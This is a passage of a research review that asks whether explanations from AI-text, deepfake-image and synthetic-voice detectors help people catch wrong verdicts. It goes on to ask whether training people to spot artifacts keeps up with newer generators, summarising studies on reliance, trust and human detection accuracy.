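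One group of participants saw only the verdict. A second group also saw reasons, which compared features such as punctuation and tone. A third saw the verdict and two rewrites of the mystery post by a language model, one in each candidate's style. If one rewrite needed hardly any changes, that candidate was probably the author. A fourth group saw both the reasons and the rewrites.

| What participants saw | AI right: changed a wrong answer to the right one | AI wrong: kept a right answer |
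|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.108 | 0.467 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.142 | 0.492 |
| Verdict and rewrites | 0.125 | 0.542 |
| Verdict, reasons and rewrites | 0.157 | 0.322 |

Each figure is a share of all the trials in which the AI was right, or of all those in which it was wrong, including trials where the person's first answer gave them no mistake to correct or right answer to defend. None of the explanations improved overall accuracy. The AI was right exactly half the time, so agreeing with it more often could not by itself have improved accuracy.

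People shown both kinds of explanation followed the AI more readily whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy when the verdict was wrong fell significantly (*p* = 0.0003), yet they reported the largest drop in mental effort. With rewrites alone, both figures were better than with the verdict alone, which is the desired pattern. But each group had only about 24 people, and the difference between 0.467 and 0.542 could easily be due to chance.

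Confidence rose in every group, even when the AI was wrong, and it rose most in the two groups that saw reasons. Bao and colleagues conclude that rewrites are promising, and a rewrite does give readers something to compare with the original, which a highlighted word doesn't. It is unclear whether this would help with AI text, where one of the two "styles" would belong to a model that can imitate many others.

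### Cues without a verdict

Shu and colleagues tested explanations on current AI text in a randomised experiment with 1,277 people. Half of the posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 wrote the other half from summaries of the originals, with instructions to avoid familiar giveaways such as groups of three and too many em-dashes. Participants saw no verdict, but most saw a short list of cues, each beginning "Look for" and often quoting words from the post.

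| Explanation | All posts | Human-written posts | AI-generated posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Five existing approaches | 51.2–55.2% | 59.9–63.3% | below 50% |
| Trained on human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

To produce the successful lists, Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 judgments from people who had read posts with cue lists. They used these judgments to train a small network to predict how readers would answer. They then trained a language model to write lists that, based on the network's predictions, would lead readers to the correct answer.

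A gain of almost 14 points over no explanation is impressive, given that several existing approaches hardly helped. One used 18,891 human preferences to train a model to write explanations that people liked, but people who read them did no better on AI-generated posts than people who saw no explanation. As in the Vienna study of LIME, how much people liked an explanation was a poor guide to whether it helped them.

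But the lists may have helped by telling readers which answer to choose. Shu and colleagues had another language model judge whether each list suggested a human or an AI author. For AI-generated posts, 81.4% of the lists from the successful approach suggested AI, compared with less than 40% for every other approach. The other lists mostly named human-sounding features regardless of who or what had written the post, and their readers became more accurate on human-written posts but not on AI-generated ones. This is what one would expect if readers followed whatever the list suggested. Testing whether the better lists also taught people to judge the evidence would require measuring how often readers still answered correctly when a list suggested the wrong author.

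The experiment also casts doubt on the popular practice of using language models to stand in for human participants. When Shu and colleagues gave a language model the posts and ordinary cue lists from the first stage and asked it to answer as a human would, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people given the same kind of material. A model can probably recognise AI text without the cues, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether they would help a person.

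Developers of new text detectors rely on models to evaluate the detectors' explanations. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NotAI.AI*, had two models check whether explanations matched the detector's evidence, and the models approved 94.5% to 98.6% of them. Creo and Ranganath had five models compare their detector's explanations with comments by experienced ChatGPT users, a group that *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes as accurate detectors. The models preferred the detector's explanations 72.3% of the time. Creo and Ranganath say they could not afford an evaluation with people, and warn that explanations can anchor readers to a wrong verdict.

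### What teachers see

Many teachers encounter highlighting through commercial software. Broward County Public Schools in Florida is spending more than $550,000 on a three-year contract with Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company that added AI detection in 2023, according to Michigan Public (2025). Turnitin's guide for teachers, *How should I review the AI Writing report?*, describes a report with a percentage and two highlight colours. Cyan marks text that AI probably generated, and purple marks text that AI probably both generated and paraphrased.

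These highlights show which sentences the software flags, but not why. According to UW-Superior's *Canvas* help page, the software scores overlapping segments so that it can analyse each sentence together with the text around it. The reason for a flag may therefore lie outside the highlighted sentence, and a teacher who examines only a cyan sentence may miss it.

Readers can also easily misjudge how often a highlight is wrong. *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, by Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, gives a sentence-level false positive rate of about 4%, as does THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Chechitelli explains this as a 4% chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. But a false positive rate normally means the share of human-written sentences that the software highlights, which is a different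 number.

Suppose a batch of essays contains 900 human-written sentences and 100 AI-generated ones, and the software highlights 4% of the human sentences and 80% of the AI sentences. It would highlight 36 human sentences and 80 AI sentences, so 31% of the highlighted sentences would be human-written. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view*, the software hides some of these errors by showing no highlights when the overall score is between 1% and 19%, because false positives are more common in that range. Chechitelli adds that 54% of the wrongly highlighted sentences are right next to AI writing. So if a student wrote most of an essay and pasted in one AI-generated paragraph, the highlights could easily extend into the student's own work.

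Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether such highlights help teachers or editors judge correctly. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) studied a related question. Participants rated a fictitious author, then rated the author again after learning what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited and seeing those sentences highlighted. This shows how highlights affect an author's reputation, but no task required participants to spot a wrong highlight.

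The closest evidence on teachers is about grading. In a preregistered experiment in Greece, described by PsyPost, more than 1,300 teachers graded work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either an AI's or a colleague's. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the score was too harsh, the teachers' grades were 22% further from fair ones with the AI label. A false accusation of using AI is also a harsh software mistake that the teacher is supposed to catch, though grading an essay isn't the same as deciding who wrote it. Teachers can judge an essay's quality for themselves, but a highlighted sentence gives them much less evidence about who wrote it.

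## Do explanations in sentences help people notice a wrong verdict?

Written reasons leave viewers less to work out than a heat map does. A sentence such as "the crane casts no shadow on the ground" reads like a report from somebody who has looked at the picture and knows what to look for. A specific and coherent account from a human witness is normally some evidence that the witness saw something. Such an account is much weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, because the model can write one for either verdict.

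Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had ChatGPT argue both sides of factual claims. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's supporting text cited Voyager 2 and the 14 known moons. Its refuting text cited the same facts, but treated proposals for future missions as proof of a second visit and 14 as a contradiction of "more than 13". A careful reader can reject this refutation without knowing any astronomy, because 14 is more than 13.

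Explanations of images seldom contradict themselves so openly. The language models that wrote the explanations for *XPlainVerse* justified "fake" labels with cues such as inconsistent lighting and small failures of detail, and "real" labels with natural imperfections and realistic textures, so a smudged shirt button could support either label. The wording of explanations also gives little warning when a detector gets worse. One model trained on these explanations, LLaVA-1.6-7B, had an F1 score (which both missed fakes and false alarms lower) of 96% on fakes from generators in its training data and 25% on fakes from new ones. According to *XPlainVerse*, such models stayed fluent on the new fakes but cited the right visual evidence much less often.

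### What developers asked their participants

Developers usually test written explanations by asking people to rate them. The evaluation in *XPlainVerse*, from July 2026, had seven stages and ten participants, all from research groups at the developers' own institutions.

| Stage | What participants judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether an image looked real or manipulated | They called 61% of real photographs and 45% of the dataset's fakes "real" |
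| 2 | Whether an edit matched its instruction and looked realistic | 3.66 out of 5 |
| 3 | The quality of a technical explanation | 3.79 out of 5 |
| 4 | A technical explanation against one in the style of SIDA, an earlier dataset | 65% preferred the new one, 22% the SIDA one |
| 5 | A technical explanation against one by a human annotator | 62% preferred the model's, 30% the human's |
| 6 | The readability of a simple explanation | 3.94 out of 5 |
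| 7 | Which style suits which audience | Simple for ordinary users (47% to 38%), technical for analysts (74% to 8%) |

Participants gave a verdict only in the first stage, which was meant to measure how realistic the images looked, and they did so without seeing an explanation. In the later stages they rated explanations or chose between them, and never had to decide whether to believe a detector. The models that explained the fakes were given the original photograph, the editing instruction and a list of the differences, so their explanations always supported the right label.

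Participants rated the technical explanations 3.79 out of 5 for being convincing. Convincing explanations help people notice a wrong verdict only if explanations of wrong verdicts are less convincing, and the evaluation didn't include any of those. The ratings are more useful for choosing a style of explanation, but the choice of participants matters there too. These participants were researchers and, as one might expect, preferred the technical version (49% to 34%).

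*From Prediction to Explanation* (Tariq, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns heat maps into prose for non-experts, such as journalists, investigators and members of the public. A captioning model writes a sentence describing the regions highlighted in a detector's Grad-CAM map, and a language model expands that sentence into a longer explanation. Because the explanation is based on the heat map, a misleading map leads to a misleading explanation. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that the heat maps may be unfaithful and that the language model may invent details.

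Six non-experts rated the output 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, 4 for understandability and 4 for how well it conveyed the detector's reasoning. They could not judge the last of these reliably, because they had no independent view of what the detector had used. One participant compared the text to "a summary from a real person". Another praised the analysis of altered features such as "the yellow eyes (from GradCAM)". The yellow probably came from the heat map. If so, a person or the software had mistaken the overlay for a flaw in the face.

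Tariq and colleagues write that their approach significantly improves users' trust, but the participants did not rate trust and the study had no comparison group. A system that explained its wrong verdicts just as fluently could have received the same scores.

### News stories with two planted errors

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) tested people's decisions when some of the AI's advice was wrong. Each of the 433 participants (406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists) rated how truthful eight news stories were, saw a simulated AI's rating and then rated the stories again. The AI was right about six stories but rated one true story as fake and one fake story as true.

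One group saw only the AI's rating and basic details of the article, such as its source. A second group also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a short written explanation instead. People wrote these explanations, which therefore represent what an ideal system might produce.

With all three versions combined, the AI's help raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 73% to 82%. Journalists scored 88% alone and 89% with help. Schmitt and colleagues credit the written explanations with bringing crowdworkers close to the journalists' level, but the evidence is thin. They rely on the finding that the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly with written explanations (*p* = 0.32). Only about ten journalists used each version, and the difference wasn't significant with the bare rating either (*p* = 0.06). The published tests of accuracy compare crowdworkers with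 journalists within each version, but don't compare the versions with each other.

The results on trust are clearer. Crowdworkers trusted the AI more when they saw highlights or written explanations than when they saw the rating alone (*p* < 0.01 for both), and trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. The AI was wrong about the same two stories in every version, so the explanations raised trust even though the AI was no more accurate.

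Schmitt and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI's rating. Somebody who first rated a story 40% true, saw an AI rating of 80% and moved to 60% would score 0.5. Both crowdworkers and journalists moved less when the AI was wrong, and journalists moved much less than crowdworkers. But both groups became less accurate on the two mislabelled stories after seeing the AI's rating.

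The overall accuracy figures also give a minimum for how often people rejected the AI's wrong verdicts. Anyone who copied all its verdicts would have scored 75%. The crowdworkers scored 82%, so they must have rejected at least 28% of the wrong verdicts. The journalists scored 89%, so they must have rejected at least 56%. The errors were easier to notice because the researchers had chosen a clearly true story and a clearly fake one for the two wrong verdicts.

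Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations led to "blind trust", especially among crowdworkers. However, they break down responses to wrong advice by type of story, not by whether people saw a written explanation. Their results therefore show that people sometimes followed a wrong AI, but not that written explanations made them do so more often than the bare rating did.

### Explaining why somebody altered a picture

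An explanation can also describe the purpose of a fake instead of its flaws. In *Enhancing Image Comprehension* (Ahmed, Busireddy and Dey, 2025), 90 people browsed 45 social media posts, 15 of which had altered or synthetic images on political subjects. One image showed the gun-control campaigner Emma González tearing up the US Constitution. In the original photograph, she was tearing up a paper shooting target.

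Thirty participants read only a description of what had changed in each image. Another thirty read a contrastive explanation, which gave the reason for making one alteration rather than another (for example, tearing up the Constitution provokes more anger than tearing up ordinary paper). The remaining thirty read a teleological explanation, which described the goal of the alteration and its background, such as González's activism.

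Afterwards, without seeing the images, people correctly recalled the altered part in 87% of cases with contrastive explanations, 83% with teleological ones and 75% with the plain description. Those who had read either of the longer explanations also gave better accounts of why somebody had altered the image. But Ahmed and colleagues scored these accounts by their textual similarity to the explanations, so participants could do well by repeating what they had read, and the plain description contained no motive to repeat.

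The experiment did not measure trust or the ability to tell real images from fake ones, and every "altered" label was correct. If a detector had wrongly flagged a genuine photograph of a politician at a rally, a contrastive explanation would have given a culprit and a motive for a manipulation that never happened. People would presumably have remembered that false explanation better too.

In a second study, Ahmed and colleagues asked two journalism students to rate explanations without knowing who or what had written them. Crowdworkers' explanations averaged 47 words and came last on every criterion. Journalism students' explanations averaged 85 words and language models' averaged 117, and the raters found the two about equally clear. Together with the preference for model-written explanations in *XPlainVerse*, this suggests that writing quality is no longer much of an obstacle. It also means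 that good writing can't help a reader decide which verdicts to doubt.

### Talking to a chatbot about a doubtful picture

A reader can question a chatbot, which might expose weak reasons that the reader would miss in a fixed paragraph. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) gave 80 people four news items, each a headline with a picture. Participants rated their belief in each item, discussed it with a chatbot for three rounds and rated it again. Some genuine items looked fake, such as a photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's.

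Accuracy rose from about 60% before the conversations to about 90% after them. When people judged four new items without the chatbot, accuracy was back at 60%, not significantly different from the start (*p* = 0.88). So the conversations changed people's minds about particular items but did not make them better at judging new ones, at least in one short session.

Rani and colleagues did not measure trust or separate right advice from wrong advice, and their chatbot may have rarely given wrong advice. One of their prompts instructs the model to persuade the user that the news is fake or real "based on ground truth". Another combines persuasion with a search for ten artifacts, such as asymmetric irises and weird hands. In a preliminary test with this combined prompt, GPT-4o was right every time when it had the picture and a Google search on the headline. People who simply accepted such a chatbot's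 answers would improve a great deal without noticing anything in the pictures.

In the preliminary test, the chatbot's accuracy also seems to have depended much more on the search than on visual details such as irises and hands. With a prompt that asked only for artifacts, GPT-4o judged 71% of items correctly when it had both the picture and the search, 79% with the search alone and 36% with the picture alone. The last figure is low partly because the model declined to answer half the time, but even when it answered, it was right only 71% of the time. With the combined prompt, however, adding the picture to the search raised accuracy from 79% to 100%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 items, so small differences mean little.

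### Two fact-checking experiments that seem to disagree

Fact-checking experiments show more directly what happens when a well-written explanation supports a wrong verdict. Si and colleagues divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group had no help, another read passages from Wikipedia, and a third read ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

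In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims and an AI's verdict on each. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw a certainty score with each verdict and could open the two source documents behind it. One group received nothing more, a second also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, for example where the documents conflicted. Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, rather than answering "true" or "false".

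| Experiment | What participants had | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Nothing | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Si and colleagues | Verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents and verdict | 73% | 36% | 37 |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents, verdict and explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 |
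| Warren and colleagues | Documents, verdict and explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 |

In the first two rows, people never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so they agreed with it only by coincidence.

Overall, Si and colleagues' participants judged 74% of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanations and 59% without help. Readers of the Wikipedia passages did about as well (73%) but took two and a half times as long. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for readers of the passages. People who read the explanations also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. When asked how they had decided, they often answered that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it contained quotations, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted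 ChatGPT.

In the agreement model, roughly two thirds of the gain in accuracy came from people agreeing with ChatGPT more often. The rest came from a wider gap between how often they agreed with right verdicts and how often they agreed with wrong ones, though with 16 people in each group, that widening could be due to chance. A more basic limitation is that no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without the explanation, so the verdict alone might have misled people just as much.

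Warren and colleagues did include a group that saw only the verdict, and explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's prediction (*p* = 0.164). This held whether the AI was right or wrong. Trust and confidence did not change significantly either. A modest effect is still possible. People who read an explanation of the verdict followed wrong advice 4 percentage points more often than people who saw only the verdict. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −4 to +12 points if we treat each answer as independent.

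The source documents are the most likely reason over-reliance was lower in this experiment. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true. People often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question. Some participants used the documents to check the explanations. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

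People also checked less when they had explanations, with 55% to 57% opening all the documents, compared with 83% of those without explanations. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the explanations more and the documents less. Checking was unusually easy here, because the documents were on the same screen. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people opened links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

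Si and colleagues also found that people followed wrong explanations less often when they had the Wikipedia passages as well as ChatGPT's explanation, though they were no more accurate overall than people with the passages alone. Showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim side by side had much the same effect. People judging a suspected deepfake usually have no documents to consult, and neither experiment compared verdicts with and without explanations in that situation.

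### When the picture is the only document

Viewers can sometimes check an explanation against the picture itself, as they would check a summary against its source document. If a detector's explanation mentions a sixth finger, the viewer can count the fingers. Finding only five is a good reason to doubt the verdict only if false details are more common in explanations of wrong verdicts than of correct ones. Written explanations often mention flaws that aren't there, so a viewer who rejected every verdict explained with a false detail would also reject many correct ones.

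A true detail in an explanation can mislead people more than a false one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a genuine photograph and the explanation cites a blurred jawline. The viewer sees the blur and concludes that she has checked the verdict, but she has confirmed only that the blur exists, and ordinary compression could have caused it. In the Neptune example, a reliable source that lists 14 moons is enough to establish that there are more than 13. To judge whether a blurred jawline supports the verdict, the viewer would need to know how often genuine photographs have one, and few people do. Her check may leave her more confident in a wrong verdict than a bare label would have.

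Some fakes can be checked against outside evidence. An edited photograph has an original, and Ahmed and colleagues could show it beside the altered version for nine of their 15 images. A picture of a public event should fit other reports of the event, which is presumably why a search helped the chatbot in Rani and colleagues' preliminary test. An explanation that links to the original or to the reports would resemble the ones Warren and colleagues tested, so their reassuring result may well apply to these pictures. It is much less likely to apply to a generated face on a dating profile or a cloned voice on the telephone, because there is usually no original or report to compare it with.

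## Do people who learn to look for artifacts keep up with new generators?

A viewer who reads that a fake portrait has mismatched earrings will probably check the earrings on the next portrait too. Each explanation therefore teaches people what fakes look like, and they may apply the lesson long after they have closed the detector. This helps as long as new fakes have the same flaw. Once they don't, viewers may trust a fake because its earrings match or doubt a real photograph of a woman wearing an odd pair.

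A direct test would follow a detector's users as several new generators replace old ones. The available evidence is less direct and comes mostly from training studies, in which researchers teach people about artifacts and then test them without a detector. The researchers pick clear examples of real artifacts, and the participants know they are supposed to learn. A detector's explanation, by contrast, may point to the wrong thing, and a user who only wants the verdict may hardly read it. In Rani and colleagues' experiment, three rounds of conversation about each picture left people no better at judging new ones. However, a moderator who uses a detector every day sees far more examples than any training study offers.

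A lesson can also fail because people forget it or because generators stop making the errors it describes. Retesting people after two weeks on similar images measures forgetting. To find out whether the lesson is out of date, researchers have to test people on a generator it didn't cover, ideally a newer one.

### Tips, examples and games

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of training in an experiment with 1,200 people in the United States. One group read short tips about common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers or a reflection that doesn't match the person. A second saw the same tips with an example image for each, and a third looked for the errors in a timed game. A fourth practised on ten images and learned after each one whether they had been right. The fifth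 read a paragraph on how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake. The researchers later registered their hypotheses and repeated the experiment with 600 new participants.

| Training | Fakes recognised, first study | Real images recognised, first study | Fakes recognised, repeat | Real images recognised, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
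| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 69.2% | 85.0% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 80.2% |

In the first study, the tips with examples raised recognition of fakes by 13 percentage points and the written tips by 7.5. The other three kinds of training had no significant effect in that study, although the game did help in the repeat study.

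The results are less clear than the abstract's claim that the training achieved this "while maintaining trust in real images". Geissler and colleagues tested whether any change in the recognition of real images was smaller than five points, and in the first study the test was inconclusive for every kind of training. Recognition of real images was four points lower among people who had seen the example images than in the untrained group, with a confidence interval from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. In the repeat this loss disappeared, but the game reduced recognition of real images by 8.5 points, a significant loss.

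Two thirds of the images were fake, and in such a test extra suspicion does little harm to overall accuracy. If the four-point loss in the first study was a real effect, the tips with examples would lower people's overall accuracy wherever fewer than about 23% of the images are fake, which probably includes most news sites and family group chats.

Two weeks later, none of the trained groups in the first study did significantly better than the untrained group. In the repeat study, people who had seen the example images still recognised 77.5% of fakes, compared with 68.9% for untrained people (*p* < 0.05). So the benefit of the best lesson may last a couple of weeks, at least for some people.

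These results are limited evidence about new generators. Four of the lesson's five example images came from DALL-E 3, and the fifth was the well-known fake of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Half of the test fakes had gone viral, and the others came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and a campaign group's collection. People therefore saw fakes from generators that the lesson hadn't covered, but the main results combine all the fakes, and the follow-up drew on the same stock of images. Some of the tips should also stay useful longer than others. Generators can get better at drawing hands, but the Pope in a fashionable puffer jacket is an unlikely scene however realistic the image looks.

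### Training on one face generator and testing on another

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) trained people with synthetic faces from StyleGAN3 and tested them on faces from both StyleGAN3 and its predecessor, StyleGAN2. Half of the test faces were real, and the rest were split equally between the two generators. The StyleGAN2 faces had no obvious artifacts. One group studied artifacts in accessories, skin texture and backgrounds. Another looked at real faces and then at a synthetic face presented as a blend of them, and a third did both. All 237 participants judged 32 faces before the training, after the first session and after the second.

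Chen and colleagues conclude that the skill did not carry over to StyleGAN2, because people recognised 78.3% of the StyleGAN3 faces but only 50.5% of the StyleGAN2 ones. However, both figures are averages over all three rounds, including the one before any training. The paper also gives the accuracy on fakes in each round and the gap between the two generators, which is enough to calculate the accuracy for each generator in each round.

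| Round | StyleGAN3 faces called fake | StyleGAN2 faces called fake | Real faces called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| After one session | 84% | 59% | 41% |
| After two sessions | 83% | 57% | 43% |

Before the training, people called StyleGAN2 faces fake exactly as often as real ones, so they could not tell them apart. After one session, they called StyleGAN2 faces fake 18 percentage points more often than real ones. They also called more real faces fake than before, so part of the increase in StyleGAN2 faces caught came from greater suspicion, but most of it did not. The skill seems to have carried over to some extent, though practice may have contributed because there was no untrained group. StyleGAN2 is also the older of the two generators, and this result doesn't guarantee that the skill will carry over to newer ones.

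When Chen and colleagues asked participants what they had learned, 24 of 236 (10.2%) mentioned artifacts that the training hadn't covered, such as an extra tooth, and another 34 said they had learned to look closely at details in general. This is hopeful because people who look for anything odd depend less on any one flaw. But 71% named at least one artifact from the lesson, and people who look for oddities can also find them in real faces.

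The training also made participants worse at recognizing real faces, and they apparently didn't notice. Their accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 57% over the three rounds, while their confidence in those judgments stayed at about 80%. The decline was largest among people who had done best at the start and studied only artifacts. Their accuracy on real faces fell from 76% to 54%, compared with a fall from 78% to 72% among good starters who had seen how a synthetic face relates to real ones. Some decline is normal among people selected for high first-round scores, but that applies to both groups. Chen and colleagues blame the artifact lesson for showing only fakes, so that nobody learned how odd a real face can look. If they are right, a detector that explains only its "fake" verdicts might have the same effect.

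*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used StyleGAN3 for both the training and the test. The training took about five minutes and consisted of six faces with artifacts, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth, and ten practice faces with feedback. Among people of ordinary ability, those without training recognised 31% of the fakes and those with training recognised 51%. However, the published averages imply that trained people also called roughly half of the real faces fake, so they did about as well as they would have by guessing.

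A second version of the test showed two faces side by side, one of them always fake, so that general suspicion couldn't help. Training raised accuracy from 42% to 48%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. People with exceptional face recognition went from 54% to 64%. Gray and colleagues write that the training depends on the images having artifacts. They also suspect that the exceptional group used other cues, because these people were better even without training and gained about as much from it as everyone else.

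Faces from the same generator can evidently be easy or hard to recognise as fake. Untrained people recognised 68% of the StyleGAN3 faces in Chen and colleagues' test but 31% of those in Gray and colleagues' test. Gray and colleagues had left out faces with glasses or hats, which are among the things generators get wrong. Anyone making a fake profile can select pictures the same way.

Older results were modest too. Gray and colleagues summarise two experiments with StyleGAN2 faces. In one, Nightingale and Farid (2022) improved accuracy by about ten points with a short lesson on artifacts and feedback on every answer. In the other, first released in 2022, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg compared no training with three kinds of training: labelled examples of synthetic faces, advice about rendering flaws, and the same advice with reminders. Gray and colleagues put accuracy at around 60% for the trained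 groups and 51% for the untrained group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### A warning before the video

A detector's explanation is often shorter than these lessons and closer to a warning. In *Unmasking Illusions*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) tested a warning on 110 people who judged 40 audiovisual clips, half of them fake, and then judged the same clips again. Half of the participants first read a note about deepfakes that listed signs to look for: inconsistent shadows, hair that blends badly into the background, lips out of step with the speech, brief glitches and facial expressions that don't fit the sound.

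The note made no significant difference to accuracy. People who had read it seemed more confident, but Hashmi and colleagues report no statistical test of that difference. Mean confidence was 77.6% and mean accuracy 65.6%, but both figures cover all 110 participants, so they don't show that the note made people overconfident.

The warning may have failed because everybody learned the correct answer after each clip, which could have taught the unwarned half the same signs. Each half also had only 55 people, too few to reveal a small benefit. Better generators are a less likely reason than the feedback, because the fakes came from FakeAVCeleb, a dataset made with older tools such as Faceswap and the lip-syncing program Wav2Lip, which often leave the kind of flaw the warning described.

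### Faces that are too regular

If artifacts keep disappearing, people could learn to look for something else. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reported in June that researchers in Australia had nearly doubled people's accuracy by teaching them to do this. Macdonald explains that glitches such as a wonky ear can vanish with a software update or a different prompt, whereas generated faces tend towards the average.

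In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people to attend to their overall impression of a face. All 45 improved on faces they hadn't seen in training, and a control study ruled out practice as the explanation. Participants' confidence also began to match their accuracy, which it hadn't done before the training. The Australian National University's article on the experiment, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, lists the six qualities that participants learned to consider: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness.

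Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and untrained people take these qualities as signs of a real person. This may be why the gain was so large. People who are right only 35% of the time in a two-choice test are already responding to a useful cue but misinterpreting it, and they would be right 65% of the time if they reversed every answer. Artifact training, by contrast, requires people to find a detail that may not be there.

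Macdonald writes about AI image generators in general, but the experiment used faces from the StyleGAN family, whose latest version dates from 2021. UVic, a Canadian university, repeated the training with similar success. In its *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the training works on other AI faces. Dawel and colleagues claim only that the method "may offer a more durable defense" than training on artifacts alone.

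Even that lesson may not last, because the average look is also a trace of how a generator works, and somebody who wants a convincing profile picture can ask for a crooked nose and a memorable scar. The lesson could also lead viewers to mistake real people with regular features for fakes, especially in retouched photographs. In UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), Dawel says that being "too right" gives away the most advanced AI faces. Viewers who believe this can take either a flaw or the lack of one as evidence of a fake.

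### More doubt about real voices

Listeners already seem to have become more suspicious. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes an online game in which people judged whether short audio clips were real or fake. The game collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 participants on 138 systems for synthesising or converting speech. The paper compares these results with those from a 2021 version, which had 472 participants and 13 systems.

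| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, while accuracy on real speech fell by 8.6 points. Müller and Choong infer that people have become more distrustful of real speech, not worse at hearing artifacts.

Listeners probably did grow more suspicious between 2021 and 2026, but fakes also seem to have become harder to hear. If only suspicion had changed, listeners would have caught more fakes as well as doubting more real clips. On the standard assumption of two bell curves of equal width, listeners with the hearing skills of 2021 and the suspicion of 2026 would have recognised about 80% of the fakes, but the actual listeners in 2026 recognised 71%. The extra suspicion seems to have roughly offset the harder fakes, while leading people to doubt more real speakers. The results for different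 systems support this. People recognised 75.4% of clips from an older type of system, but 61.3% of those from commercial services and 65.9% of those from systems built like language models. Newer systems aren't always harder to detect, though, because people also recognised 76.8% of clips from flow-matching models, another recent type.

The study can't show that explanations caused the suspicion. After each answer, players saw the correct answer and a detector's verdict, but not the reasons for the verdict. Müller and Choong also didn't ask whether players had read about artifacts or used a detector elsewhere. News about phone scams that use cloned voices could have made people suspicious even if they had never seen an explanation.

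The comparison between the years is also rough. The players chose to take part, and they were mostly different people in the two years. The real clips also changed, because two of the three collections that supplied them in 2026 did not exist in 2021. If the new recordings were noisier, listeners might have doubted them more in 2021 as well. The game also showed difficult systems more often than easy ones, so the accuracy on fakes partly depends on that selection. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells detectors.) Still, a drop of this size in people's trust of real speech deserves a better test, and a training study that reports only how many fakes people catch would not show such a drop.

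### People who use language models every day

The most impressive results come from untrained people. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-generated, and to explain each answer. Four people who seldom or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about half of the human-written ones as AI-generated. Five who often used them for writing or editing caught 93% in the same test and very rarely mislabeled human writing, although they never received feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

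Russell and colleagues tested the five first on articles from GPT-4o, then on articles from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI released o1 during the study, and the researchers added articles from its strongest version, o1-Pro. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the situation a detector's user faces when a new generator arrives.

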